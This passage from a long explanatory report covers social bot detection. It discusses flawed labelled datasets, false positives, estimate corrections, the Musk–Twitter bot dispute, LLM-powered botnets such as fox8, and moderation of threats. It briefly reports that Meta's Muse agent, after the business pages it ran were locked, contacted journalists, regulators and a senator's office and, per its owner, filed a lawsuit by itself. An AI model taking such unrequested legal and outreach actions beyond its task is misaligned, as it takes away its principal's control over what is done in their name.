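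Other datasets had similar flaws. Caverlee-2011 contains spam accounts that approached decoy accounts over about eight months from December 2009. Spam accounts rarely last long, so very few of those caught were more than a month old when the collection began. An account's creation date therefore separated bots from humans well, but mainly because of when the data was collected. In TwiBot-20, the useful feature was whether Twitter had verified the account. Every verified account was automatically labelled human, and because the collection started from famous users, it probably included an unusually large number of verified accounts.

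RTbust-2019 is the clearest exception. The best model beat the simple rules by 22 points, but it used the time between an account's retweets, which Hays and colleagues didn't have. The people who labelled the dataset had picked out bots by their suspicious retweet timing, so a simple rule with the same information might have matched the model.

### Why detectors fail on other datasets

Simple rules would be enough to detect bots, and would work on every dataset, if bots really differed from people in a few obvious ways. Hays and colleagues tested whether models work across datasets by training one on each dataset and trying it on each of the others. They used random forests, each combining the votes of 100 decision trees, and gave them the four facts about an account that nearly all the datasets contain: how many followers it has, how many accounts it follows, how many tweets it has posted,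 and how many lists include it.

Most of the resulting detectors were no better than guessing on a new dataset, and a few were clearly worse. A detector that has learned from very active bots and quiet humans will get most accounts wrong in a dataset where the humans are the active ones. Combining datasets for training didn't help much. For seven of the ten datasets held back in turn, a detector trained on all the others had a balanced accuracy of 62% or lower. The exceptions were the two Cresci sets and one from the 2018 US elections, which share accounts or collection methods with other datasets.

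Hays and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with every feature that each pair of datasets had in common. This helps answer the objection that four features, compared with Botometer's thousand, made the test too hard. They did not measure Botometer's error rate on a random sample of Twitter users, but their work does show that a high score on one of these datasets is poor evidence of accuracy anywhere else.

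Botometer's developers argued that they could handle new kinds of bots by adding datasets and training a separate classifier for each type, such as spammers or fake followers. Hays and colleagues tested the underlying assumption that bots of one type resemble each other, whichever dataset they come from. A small decision tree identified which of seven datasets a spam bot belonged to with a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with less than 15% for guessing. For fake followers, a single question separated the two available datasets almost perfectly. Hays and colleagues concluded that adding even many more datasets would help little if researchers kept collecting them in the same way.

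*Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery*, a 2025 paper on detectors that use social connections, found the same problem within a single dataset, which it divided into ten communities of closely linked accounts. Detectors trained on labelled accounts in one community did not transfer well to the others, although the data was otherwise the same. The paper's own method raised average accuracy across communities by only 1.7% over the model it was built on.

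*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop a detector from learning the quirks of its datasets. The method turns each profile into a standard text and uses a language model to summarise the account's posts by theme, mood and style. During training, a second program predicts which dataset the account came from. When the prediction is correct, the training adjusts the detector to rely less on the features that identified the dataset. In the earthquake example, this should make the detector rely less on the word, because it identifies the dataset as well as the humans in it.

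Qiao and colleagues trained their detector on 13 datasets and tested it on two newer ones, where it outperformed the existing methods they compared. This is a more realistic test than holding back some accounts from the same collection, because a detector in use always has to classify bots that are newer than its training data. But two datasets are not many, and the existing methods perform poorly on data they weren't trained on, so outperforming them doesn't show that the detector is accurate.

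### People whom detectors take for bots

In all these tests, researchers treat the labels as correct. Hays and colleagues report that Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil checked accounts by hand and found many false positives in popular datasets. If a dataset labels a human as a bot, the detector learns to flag similar people, and when it flags them in the test, the researchers count that as a success.

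Labellers also have biases. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to think an account is a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A dataset labelled mostly by people on one side of an argument could teach a detector to flag the other side, and the detector's test results would not show this.

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser found in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020) that a tool could give the same account different results over time because the account's activity had changed. For example, if a teacher who normally tweets once a week posts 200 times during a June conference, a detector that looks at recent activity might score the teacher as human in May and as a bot in June.

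Repeated checks increase the number of humans mistaken for bots if a researcher counts every account that has ever crossed the threshold. If each check had a 5% false positive rate and errors were independent, twelve monthly checks would wrongly flag 46% of humans at least once. In practice, a detector tends to flag the same unusual people repeatedly, so the figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

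Some of these errors may come from how people used Botometer. The service never set an official score above which an account was a bot. According to Elmas, users conventionally treated only scores near 0 or 1 as confident, but many studies were less careful. On a 1-to-5 version of the scale, researchers used thresholds from 2.5 to 4, and *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) warns that the common choice of 2.5 increases the risk of false positives. Botometer also counted partly automated accounts as bots, so finding a person behind a flagged account doesn't necessarily mean the flag was wrong.

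Both points are fair but limited. Anyone who wants to count bots has to choose a threshold, and one near 1 avoids false positives but misses more bots. A looser definition also can't explain why detectors fail on datasets whose bots are clearly bots.

Elmas, who works at the observatory that runs Botometer, offers some indirect evidence that suspicion of bots isn't random. Elmas identified 801 accounts that at least five different people had checked on the same day. These accounts had higher bot scores than others, and by August 2026 X had suspended 22% of them, compared with an estimated 13% of checked accounts in general. However, X suspends accounts for many reasons, so a suspension doesn't prove that software ran the account. Elon Musk's account drew the most checks in one day, from 217 people, though it scored 0.30 when first checked, on the human side of the scale.

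### Which groups are most at risk

People who post very little are harder to classify. In repeated tests on the Cresci-2015 dataset, *FISSION* misclassified 20 accounts every time. Of those, 60% had fewer than 20 recorded actions, compared with 23% of all accounts in the dataset. This sample is tiny and includes bots that the detector missed, but the pattern makes sense because a detector has little data on somebody who has posted three times in a year.

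Detectors may also wrongly flag new users. In the data behind *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), bot accounts were on average about two years newer than human accounts. They had fewer followers, more often kept the default profile, and almost never had a verified badge. Somebody who joined last week and hasn't added a photograph fits the same description. A detector that relies on these features will tend to flag such people while missing bots on old accounts. These patterns also don't hold everywhere. Hays and colleagues cite a study of accounts sold on the black market for retweets, which found that the bots were not typically new or highly active.

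Ng and colleagues compared the accuracy of BotBuster, a multilingual bot detector, on users who tweet mainly in English and on all other users. It averaged 98.7% for the English users and 96.9% for the others across nine datasets, so its error rate was more than twice as high for the others. One of the nine rows in their results repeats another row's accuracies, which seems to be a copying mistake. Without that row, the gap shrinks from 1.8 percentage points to about 1.3.

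Even so, this doesn't show that BotBuster wrongly flags more people who write in other languages, because the extra errors could be missed bots rather than false positives. Many of the non-English posts were in European languages with plenty of training data, so results may be worse for speakers of languages with less. To find out whom detectors wrongly flag, researchers would need to report the false positive rate separately for each group, using accounts they had confirmed were run by humans.

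### Correcting an estimate for errors

If a detector flags 20% of a network's accounts, it is tempting to report that 20% are bots. But the flagged accounts include some humans, and some bots escape. The share that the detector flags has two parts:

flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, or the share of genuine accounts that the detector correctly leaves alone. Rearranging the equation gives the true share:

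true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector flags 20% of accounts and catches 80% of bots (a recall of 0.80). If its specificity is 95%, the true share of bots is 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 20%. This happens to match the raw figure because the detector wrongly flags one human for every bot it misses. If its specificity is 85%, the true share is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or 7.7%.

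| Specificity | False positive rate | True share of bots if the detector flags 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 24.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 85% | 15% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% |

If 77 of 1,000 accounts are bots, the detector catches about 62 of them. With a specificity of 85%, it also flags about 138 of the 923 humans, for a total of 200 flags, or a fifth of all accounts. The last row of the table shows that a detector could flag the same share of accounts even if none of them were bots.

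The correction requires the detector's recall and specificity on the accounts being studied. Figures from a public dataset can't be used because they don't carry over to other accounts. To measure recall and specificity, a researcher would have to draw a random sample of accounts from the network and have people label it carefully. But if the sample is large enough, the researcher can estimate the share of bots from those labels alone, without a detector.

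Some researchers try to avoid choosing a single threshold instead. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, a study of Twitter users who supported cancer misinformation, averages its results over all of Botometer's thresholds from 2.5 to 4. On average, 48.5% of the users counted as bots. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it doesn't correct for the errors at any of the thresholds. If Botometer caught 80% of bots on average, the true share of bots would be 58% with a specificity of 95% and 21% with a specificity of 60%.

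### Shares of what?

Estimates also disagree because some count accounts and others count posts. A researcher who collects tweets gets mostly accounts that tweet a lot, as automated accounts often do. In the data behind *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, bots posted 25.7 times a day on average and humans 4.8 times, although both groups varied enormously. At those averages, if 5% of a network's accounts were bots, they would write about 22% of its posts, so two researchers could report 5% and 22% without mislabelling any accounts.

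Estimates of how many accounts are bots also depend on the topic studied. Ng and colleagues note that researchers usually collect accounts by searching for keywords or hashtags about a political or health event. A hashtag that a bot network is promoting will have a much higher share of bots than the rest of the site, so it is a poor basis for estimating the share across the whole site.

### Twitter's 5% and Musk's 20%

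Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion in April 2022. Within weeks he publicly disputed the company's estimate that fake and spam accounts made up less than 5% of its users. On 17 May he claimed the figure was at least 20%.

Twitter's estimate came from people who reviewed accounts sampled from what Twitter called its monetizable daily active users (mDAU), the people or accounts that logged in on a given day and that it could show advertisements to. Chance alone couldn't explain the disagreement, because in a random sample of a few thousand accounts it would usually move an estimate of 5% by less than one percentage point.

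Musk's figure had a weaker basis. He later testified that his impression of the number of bots came from using Twitter himself, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026). He also said he understood that most people in mDAU only read and left no visible trace. When a lawyer suggested that he was using the wrong denominator, he said he was using the number "that people can experience".

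That answer reasonably describes what matters to a user, but it doesn't contradict Twitter's figure. On a network with 1,000 daily users, 750 might only read. If 50 of the 250 who post are spam accounts, spammers make up 5% of daily users but 20% of the accounts that people notice. Musk might have experienced what he described even if Twitter's estimate was correct.

False positives could produce the same gap. A detector that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 17% of non-bot accounts would flag 20% of all accounts when slightly under 5% were bots. An outsider who treated that 20% as the share of bots would have agreed with Musk.

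Twitter's own estimate could also have been too low. If its reviewers had recognised only one fake account in four, and never mistaken a genuine user for a fake, they would have counted 5% when the true share was 20%. The reviewers had private data, so they probably did better than that. But Facebook's reviewers found that many accounts that had passed its identity challenges were abusive, which gives some reason for caution. Twitter never published its samples, and nobody outside the company could measure how many fakes its reviewers missed. The public evidence therefore doesn't settle the true share, although it gives much less support to 20% of daily users than to 20% of what people saw.

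### What the jury decided

A jury eventually heard the dispute but didn't settle the number either. In *Pampena v. Musk*, investors who had sold Twitter shares between 13 May and 4 October 2022 argued that Musk had misled them to lower the price or escape the deal. On 20 March 2026 the jury found Musk liable for two tweets. On 13 May 2022 he had written that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until he received details supporting Twitter's 5% figure, and on 17 May that it "cannot move forward" until the company's chief executive proved the figure.

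The jury rejected the rest of the case. Associated Press' *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase* (2026) reports that jurors did not hold Musk liable for a podcast remark, which they regarded as an opinion, and found that he had not carried out a scheme to defraud investors.

Jurors didn't have to work out how many accounts were bots. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Jury to Decide if Twitter Deal 'On Hold' Post Was Fraud* explains that the verdict form asked whether Musk had made materially false statements and by how much they had lowered the share price each day. The tweet of 17 May included the 20% claim, as The D&O Diary (2026), a legal blog, notes, but a finding that the tweet misled investors doesn't show which part was false or what the real percentage was.

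On 6 July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer upheld the verdict on the tweet of 13 May and overturned it on the tweet of 17 May. His reasons show that the case depended little on the number of bots. The first tweet was false because the deal had never been on hold. Musk hadn't told his bankers or Twitter to stop work, and one of the bankers testified that the tweet surprised her. Breyer set aside liability for the second tweet because the investors lacked sufficient evidence that it had caused them any loss, without ruling that its claim about bots was true.

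The judge did discuss bots as evidence of what Musk knew. Musk admitted that, before he signed the agreement, he had believed there were more bots than Twitter reported, and that he thought he could fix the problem. Breyer wrote that a jury could conclude that Musk had wanted to get out of the deal and had "used bots as a pretext". That conclusion is about Musk's motives and could be correct whatever the true share of bots was.

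Reuters' *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026) reports that Musk asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco on 23 November to overturn the Twitter fraud verdict. He argues that nothing linked the fall in the share price to a false statement, and that the judge should not have let the investors sue as a group. One of the investors' lawyers has said Musk might owe $2.6 billion plus interest. The court can rule on both arguments without deciding how many of Twitter's accounts were fake.

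### Meta's estimate for Facebook

The most recent estimate in Meta's 2026 enforcement figures is that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the last quarter of 2025. This is close to Twitter's old figure, but neither confirms the other. Some fake accounts are run by hand and some bots aren't fake, so the share of bots on Facebook could have been considerably higher or lower even if Meta's estimate is accurate.

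This share is more useful to users than the count of 1.1 billion fake accounts that Meta acted against in the same quarter, most of which probably did very little. But it is harder to check, because it depends on the fakes that Meta's other systems missed.

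## What changed when bots began to write with language models?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write a new post for every conversation at almost no cost. Before such models became cheap, someone who ran 500 fake accounts had to type the posts, copy them or fill in templates, and each method left traces in the text. Most of those traces are gone, but accounts that act together still leave others, mainly in data that only the platform holds.

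### Which clues still work

Copied text used to be the easiest clue, because a spammer who changes a word or two leaves most of the message intact. If a language model writes each diet-pill advertisement from scratch, two of them may not share even three consecutive words, and a list of known spam won't match either.

Poor grammar no longer helps much in identifying bots, and may even suggest a human writer, because people make typing errors and models seldom do. Older bots could also be recognised by their heavy use of hashtags, repetitive positive words and simple replies, according to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026). But a language model given the whole thread can write a reply that fits the conversation.

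The accounts in a network don't need to share a topic either. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* (Moon, 2026) reports that X claimed in August 2026 to have found 200,000 bots while investigating inauthentic Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them focused on opposing AI data centres, so a search for that subject would have found one in a thousand of the bots.

Language models do less to weaken detection based on timing and coordination, which doesn't depend on wording. SynchroTrap, Facebook's system for finding accounts that act together, doesn't analyze the text of posts, so its similarity scores would be the same no matter who or what wrote them. Bot operators also still need devices, network addresses and web pages for their links to point to.

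Many operators also want to be paid. If 300 accounts with different personalities all send their earnings to one bank account, good prose does little to hide the connection. A platform can also remove the financial incentive without working out who wrote what. BeInCrypto reports that in January 2026 X cut off access for apps such as Kaito, which rewarded people for posting. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by July X was using its own AI system, Grok, to remove accounts from its creator revenue-sharing programme if they solicited engagement. Payment trails are much less useful against a government that funds its own propaganda.

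Operators adapt to whatever a platform checks, so detection is more robust when it combines several kinds of evidence.

### The botnet that gave itself away

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) gave the first detailed account of a deceptive network that apparently used ChatGPT. Earlier researchers had collected only 23 bots that posted machine-written tweets, and all 23 described themselves as bots.

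The operator exposed the network by carelessly letting its software post some of ChatGPT's refusals as tweets. ChatGPT refused requests that broke its maker's rules, and its refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 were probably not bots but people sharing something ChatGPT had written.

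Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, one of which was called fox8.news. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that did so and named the network "fox8". Whoever owned the websites had registered all three within two days in February 2023. The sites shared a network address, took their articles from established publications and prompted visitors to install suspicious software.

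Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and they averaged 74 followers and about 150 tweets. Many posted stolen selfies, and only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three sites. They were much stranger as a group, because each followed about 13 others in the network, with far less variation than in real communities, where most people have few followers and a few have very many. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% for the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

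Botometer, which scores accounts one at a time, caught almost none of the fox8 bots. OpenAI's detector of AI-written text did better. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and chose the threshold that best separated the fox8 bots from an equal number of humans. They then tried the same threshold on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. When they inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Some people had high scores because they had posted little except "thank you" or "amen". OpenAI later withdrew the detector because it wasn't reliable enough.

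The sample suggests that 24% of the 9,112 accounts, or about 2,200, were bots. Fox8 accounts for roughly half of these, but the sample is small, so the number of bots outside fox8 could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,900. All of these bots had mistakenly posted the phrase. The search couldn't find a more careful operator's accounts, or even other fox8 accounts that had never posted it.

Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg". They are probably right that there were others, but their method can't show how many. They also thought such bots were still rare on Twitter in 2023.

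### Can software recognise AI-written posts?

The fox8 data was also limited because only the refusals were certainly written by ChatGPT, and people might have written some of the other tweets. Trokhymovych and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the AI-written posts themselves. They took 73,521 real messages by 6,326 people from Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages. For each message, they gave a language model the preceding discussion and a description of the person based on earlier posts, and had it write what that person might have replied. They used two models, with and without examples of the person's past conversations, and obtained 263,594 pairs of human and AI-written messages.

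Researchers trained classifiers on data from most of the people and tested them on data from the rest. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random AI-written post higher than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best classifier reached 0.969, while existing detectors reached between 0.60 and 0.70. The best classifier did worse on posts under 50 characters (0.92) than on posts over 150 (0.99), and much worse in Chinese (0.73). Posts by the larger of the two models were harder to detect, as were posts by models that had seen examples of the person's conversations.

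On the fox8 accounts, which none of the classifiers had trained on, the best AUC for a single post fell to 0.72. But when the researchers averaged the scores of all an account's posts, it rose to 0.989. Averaging helps because one post may look human by chance, but twenty are unlikely to. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the errors are independent, then:

AUC for n posts = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one post))

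Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Starting from 0.72, the formula predicts an AUC of more than 0.99 with 20 posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues measured about 0.97, which is what the formula predicts for ten posts. The measured AUC is probably lower because an account's posts resemble one another, so the errors aren't independent.

That is also why averaging can't correct every error. If someone naturally writes in the smooth style of a chatbot, more posts will make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

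Even a detector that scores 0.989 would wrongly flag many humans on a live platform. With the same bell curves, a detector that caught 95% of the bots would also flag about 5.5% of the humans. If 5% of accounts were such bots, slightly more than half of all flags would fall on humans. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms shouldn't use their models to ban accounts automatically, and that a human should review any punishment.

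The text in their own data is fairly realistic, since it consists of replies to real discussions in many languages. But half of the messages are AI-written, all come from popular channels, mainly about news, politics and finance, and nobody was trying to get them past a platform's defences. The test on fox8 is closer to real use because it involves an unfamiliar botnet. However, the researchers point out that those bots date from 2023 and had already revealed themselves, so today's are probably harder to detect. The human tweets in that test also date from years before ChatGPT, while the bots tweeted in 2023, mostly about cryptocurrency. A detector could therefore get some of its accuracy from differences in period and topic, much as detectors could use the word "earthquake" in the older Cresci-2017 dataset.

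### People against adaptive bots

The text of a post reveals little about whether a bot wrote it, but people who talk to the bots every day may notice other signs. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) examines this with data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. The experimenters recruited 225 Americans, of whom 86 took an active part, and added 80 bots. Four programs each controlled 20 bots and promoted a political message, such as support for a wealth tax or for the safety of genetically modified food.

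The programs had learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Training rewarded them when their bots gained followers or changed opinions, and penalised them when a bot detector suspended one. They decided when each bot should post, follow, like or stay quiet, and how positive a post should be. The experiment therefore tests adaptive behaviour more than AI-written prose, and shows how far we can rely on the remaining behavioural clues.

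At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected. The researchers combined these reports, giving more weight to people whose reports had been more accurate. They compared the result with several detectors and with combinations of reports and detectors.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports combined | 67% | 51% | 65% |
| BotBuster, trained on TwiBot-20 | 56% | 60% | 56% |
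| Several AI detectors combined, after training on the experiment's data | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| The same detectors combined with people's reports | 87% | 68% | 80% |

Participants reported only 77 of the 305 accounts, leaving 38 of the 80 bots unreported. Of the accounts that one person reported, 47% were bots, compared with 86% of those that four people reported, though there were only seven of these. Performance didn't improve noticeably over the five days, perhaps because nobody told the participants whether they had been right. Native English speakers did much better than others, possibly because they knew more about the American issues the bots discussed.

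People and software tended to suspect different accounts, and agreed little more often than chance would predict. Combining them brought only a small gain, although this difference should have made it worthwhile. Adding people's reports raised precision by four percentage points and left recall unchanged. La Gatta and colleagues also report a larger gain from another way of combining them, with an F1 score of 0.801. That score must be a mistake, because F1 combines precision and recall and can never exceed their average, and they report 0.741 and 0.746 for that method.

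This is the only one of the three 2026 studies in which real people interacted with active bots, but its setting was still very different from a live platform. Participants knew they were supposed to look for bots and could earn a bonus for finding them. Weighting their reports by accuracy required knowing which reports were correct, which a platform could only approximate with regular audits. Bots also seem to have made up about half of the accounts on which the researchers calculated these scores. If so, the best combination wrongly flagged between 9% and 10% of the humans. With the same error rates on a network where 5% of accounts were bots, just over a quarter of its flags would be correct.

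### Joining text with behaviour

*TRACE-Bot* combines the two kinds of evidence in one model. A small language model, GPT-2, processes the words in an account's profile, such as its name and description. A second network receives numbers about the account, including follower counts, the scores that two AI-text detectors gave its tweets, and a measure of how routine its activity is. To measure routine, the program writes the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and compresses the string like a computer file. A strict routine like ORPORPORP compresses more than a person's irregular activity usually does.

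The researchers tested it on the fox8 accounts and on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated bots. The most revealing results came from versions of the model given only part of the information.

| Information the model received | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| AI-text scores for tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Pattern of tweets, retweets and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

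A model using the profile alone did as well as the full model on fox8 and better on the simulated bots. These tests don't support combining text with behaviour, though the idea may still be sound. They suggest that the bot profiles in both datasets were too easy to tell from the human ones. Many fox8 profiles mention cryptocurrency, and the human profiles come from collections made years earlier, so a classifier could recognise this network without learning anything general about bots that use language models.

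The model had also trained on 60% of the same accounts, so its training data included hundreds of fox8 bots. A live platform rarely has that many examples from a new network. Of the three studies, this one has the highest accuracy but the least realistic test. It would be better to train the model on fox8 and test it on a different botnet, with genuine accounts from the same months and far more humans than bots.

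### When the owner lets an assistant post

All these studies assume that an account belongs either to a person or to a bot. In November 2026, Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, sued Meta over accounts that fit neither description. In *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta*, Koebler (2026) reports that Thomas used Muse, Meta's AI agent, to run parts of the business. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. Thomas's agent, which he calls Baby Mia, generated videos and posted them on the company's Facebook pages.

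After Thomas gave the agent access to the pages, Meta's moderation system flagged it as a suspected hacker and disabled them. Thomas, who does all the company's marketing through Facebook advertisements, says that new enquiries stopped. The agent contacted journalists, regulators and the office of Senator Tim Scott, and Thomas says that it filed the lawsuit by itself. Somebody at Meta got in touch after the senator's office became involved, and Thomas soon got the accounts back, about a week after losing them. The suit claims at least $25,000 in lost work and seeks $75,000. It may well fail, but cases of platforms disabling accounts because they mistake a user's agent for a hacker will probably become common.

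The suspicion had some basis, because something other than the owner had started to operate the accounts, and a sudden change in activity is one of the few signs of a hacked account. Apparently, the system correctly detected the change of operator but wrongly classified it as unauthorized. Even a perfect detector of automation would have made the same mistake, because detecting automation doesn't show whether Thomas had permitted it.

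People who use an assistant to help write their posts create a similar problem for text detectors. A woman who asks a chatbot to correct her English before every post is a real person with her own opinions. A detector that averages its scores across her posts could be right that a chatbot produced the wording and still wrongly rate her as almost certainly a bot.

### Is "bot or human" still the right question?

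X has tried to judge accounts by whether a human physically controls them. In February 2026, its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that accounts would probably face suspension "if a human is not tapping on the screen", according to Social Media Today. PiunikaWeb reports that Bier told developers to hold off connecting bots unless they used X's official interface for software. When X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July, Bier instead objected to AI that engages with users "without a human in the loop", according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

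These rules classify some accounts differently. A shop owner who reads and approves every reply but lets an agent post it is in the loop but doesn't tap on the screen. A paid propagandist who pastes a chatbot's answers into posts from six fake profiles meets both requirements but still deceives readers.

Proof that an account belongs to a real person doesn't show who made its content either. In July 2026 Meta introduced a free badge for people whose video selfie matches their profile photos. According to PPC Land, the badge isn't available for Pages, the type of account that Thomas's business used. Even if it were, it would confirm only that Thomas is a real person and wouldn't show who had made the videos.

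Whether an account is run by a bot or a human still matters to an advertiser who wants to know how many people will see an advertisement, or to a platform that promises conversation between people. When deciding whether to close an account, it is usually better to ask who is responsible for it, whether they authorised what the software did, and whether the account misleads or spams others. On that basis, Thomas should keep the pages as long as the videos don't deceive customers, and the propagandist should lose all six profiles.

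The drawback is that responsibility and permission are harder to observe than automation. A platform could let owners register their agents, much as X already asks owners of automated accounts to identify themselves. Meta was in an unusually good position to do this for Thomas, since it makes both the agent and the system that locked the pages. Registration would spare honest users some wrongful suspensions, but deceptive operators would have no reason to register. Platforms would still need to look for coordination, shared equipment and money.

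## How does a platform decide that a post is a threat?

Shared equipment and payment trails can expose a bot network, but they don't help a platform judge a comment from one real person to another, such as "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again". *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) gives this sentence as an example of figurative speech that software mistakes for a threat. Suppose Sam posts it on Facebook under Alex's photo of the kitchen they share. Their friends would know at once whether Sam was joking, but Facebook has to decide using a written policy, a classifier's score and sometimes a reviewer who knows neither of them.

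### What the policy asks a reviewer to weigh

Read literally, Meta's violence policy prohibits Sam's comment. It bans threatening anyone with violence that could lead to death, and it counts conditional statements as threats, so "if you leave the dishes" doesn't exempt the comment. The comment may still be allowed because Meta permits casual, non-serious threats.

The target matters more when the threatened violence is less severe. For threats of serious injury, Meta considers credibility only if the target is a public figure or a group without a protected characteristic such as race or religion. It removes such threats against anyone else "regardless of credibility". If Alex is an ordinary adult, this wording is stricter on a joke about breaking Alex's legs than on one about killing Alex. A threat to slap Alex would break the rules only if Alex reported it.

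Method, time and place matter most when a threat is veiled. "I know when you get home" mentions no weapon or violence. Meta removes a coded statement like this only if it finds both a threat signal and a contextual signal. Threat signals include knowledge of the target's address or daily route, a reference to past or fictional violence, and a wish to retaliate. The contextual signal can be local expertise suggesting that violence could be imminent, a report from the target, or the fact that the target is a child. Whether the statement stays up can therefore depend on whether the target reports it. Meta also removes threats to bring weapons to places such as schools and polling stations. If nobody is present there, it treats the threat as vandalism under a different policy, as it explains in *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle*.

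Reviewers may also consider the target's public visibility and physical danger when they judge credibility. Meta presumes that a stated hope for terrorists to die is not a credible threat. It makes exceptions for people who quote a threat to condemn it or raise awareness, for milder threats in contact sports, and for some threats made in self-defence. It lists no exception for satire, so someone who writes a mock threat in a politician's voice depends on the reviewer to treat it as casual speech or condemnation.

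Many of these questions are about what the author meant. Wang and colleagues consulted the rules of other platforms in May 2024 and found the same reliance on intent. Instagram, for example, allowed people to share hate speech to challenge it, but asked them to make that intent clear. But TikTok's definition of hate speech covered content that "intends to or does" attack a protected group, so a post could break that rule whatever its author meant.

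### Word lists, trained models and language models

Facebook can't have a person consider all this for every comment, so software checks most of them first. The oldest method is a word list, which flags any post that contains a term such as "kill". It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged a post. It would flag Sam's comment along with "this commute is killing me", and it would miss "I know when you get home".

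A trained model learns from posts that people have labelled. It converts a sentence into numbers that represent the words and how they relate to one another. Training adjusts the model until its scores come close to the labels. It can learn that "kill the lights" is harmless without anybody writing a rule. But Wang and colleagues report that ToxicBERT, a model of this kind, flags Sam's comment as toxic and threatening. The opening words probably resemble many threats in its training data, and the mention of dishes doesn't lower the score enough.

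Platforms can now give a language model the written policy and the post, and ask it for a decision and a reason. When the policy changes, engineers can replace the policy text in the instructions instead of collecting thousands of new labels. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a few statements with and without context, and the context affected its answers. Four older models relied heavily on individual words. The demonstration was small and GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but it shows why the amount of information a model receives matters.

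| Type of classifier | What it sees of the thread | What it sees of the author | What it sees of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless other software extracts the text |
| Model trained on labelled posts | Earlier messages, if engineers designed it to use them | Facts such as account age, if engineers included them in training | Nothing, unless engineers add an image model |
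| Language model given the policy | Whatever the platform sends with the post | Past posts or profile details that the platform retrieves | The picture itself, if the model accepts images |

A language model can use the fact that Sam and Alex have lived together happily for three years only if the platform has evidence of it and gives the model that evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend retrieval, in which a program searches for the most relevant past exchanges and passes them to the model. It might find forty friendly comments and an old joke about the washing-up. It would find nothing if the two usually talk in person, and searching people's past conversations reduces their privacy.

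Meta credits language models with reducing nudity and sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Nudity is usually visible in the picture itself, so we can infer little about threat detection from this result.

### Labels that leave out intent

If the policy depends on what Sam meant, the examples that train a classifier should record what their authors meant, but most don't. Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 datasets of abusive posts and found that the labelling instructions mentioned intent in only 20. Labellers received some context, such as the surrounding conversation or the author's profile, in 15 datasets and had to identify the target of the abuse in 14. Only three datasets met all three conditions.

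Of 168 papers on detecting abuse, 16 used information about the user, 10 used information about the post beyond its text, and two took a platform's rules into account. Most of the classifiers in these papers therefore learned to predict how a stranger would label a sentence rather than whether its author was serious.

The review covers research published up to early 2024 and focuses on hate speech and bullying, so it can't show how Meta trains its own threat classifiers today. Platforms can also show their reviewers the thread around a post, which many academic teams did not have. However, the review's test for whether a dataset considered intent was lenient, since a dataset passed if its instructions used the word "intent" anywhere.

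Disagreement between labellers limits what a model can learn, even when their instructions are good. If ten people read Sam's comment without the thread, seven might call it a joke and three a threat. A dataset that keeps only the majority label records the comment as harmless, so the model gets no information about the disagreement. If each label comes from one person who is right 85% of the time, a perfect model will score only 85% against those labels. A model that has copied the labellers' shared mistakes could score higher.

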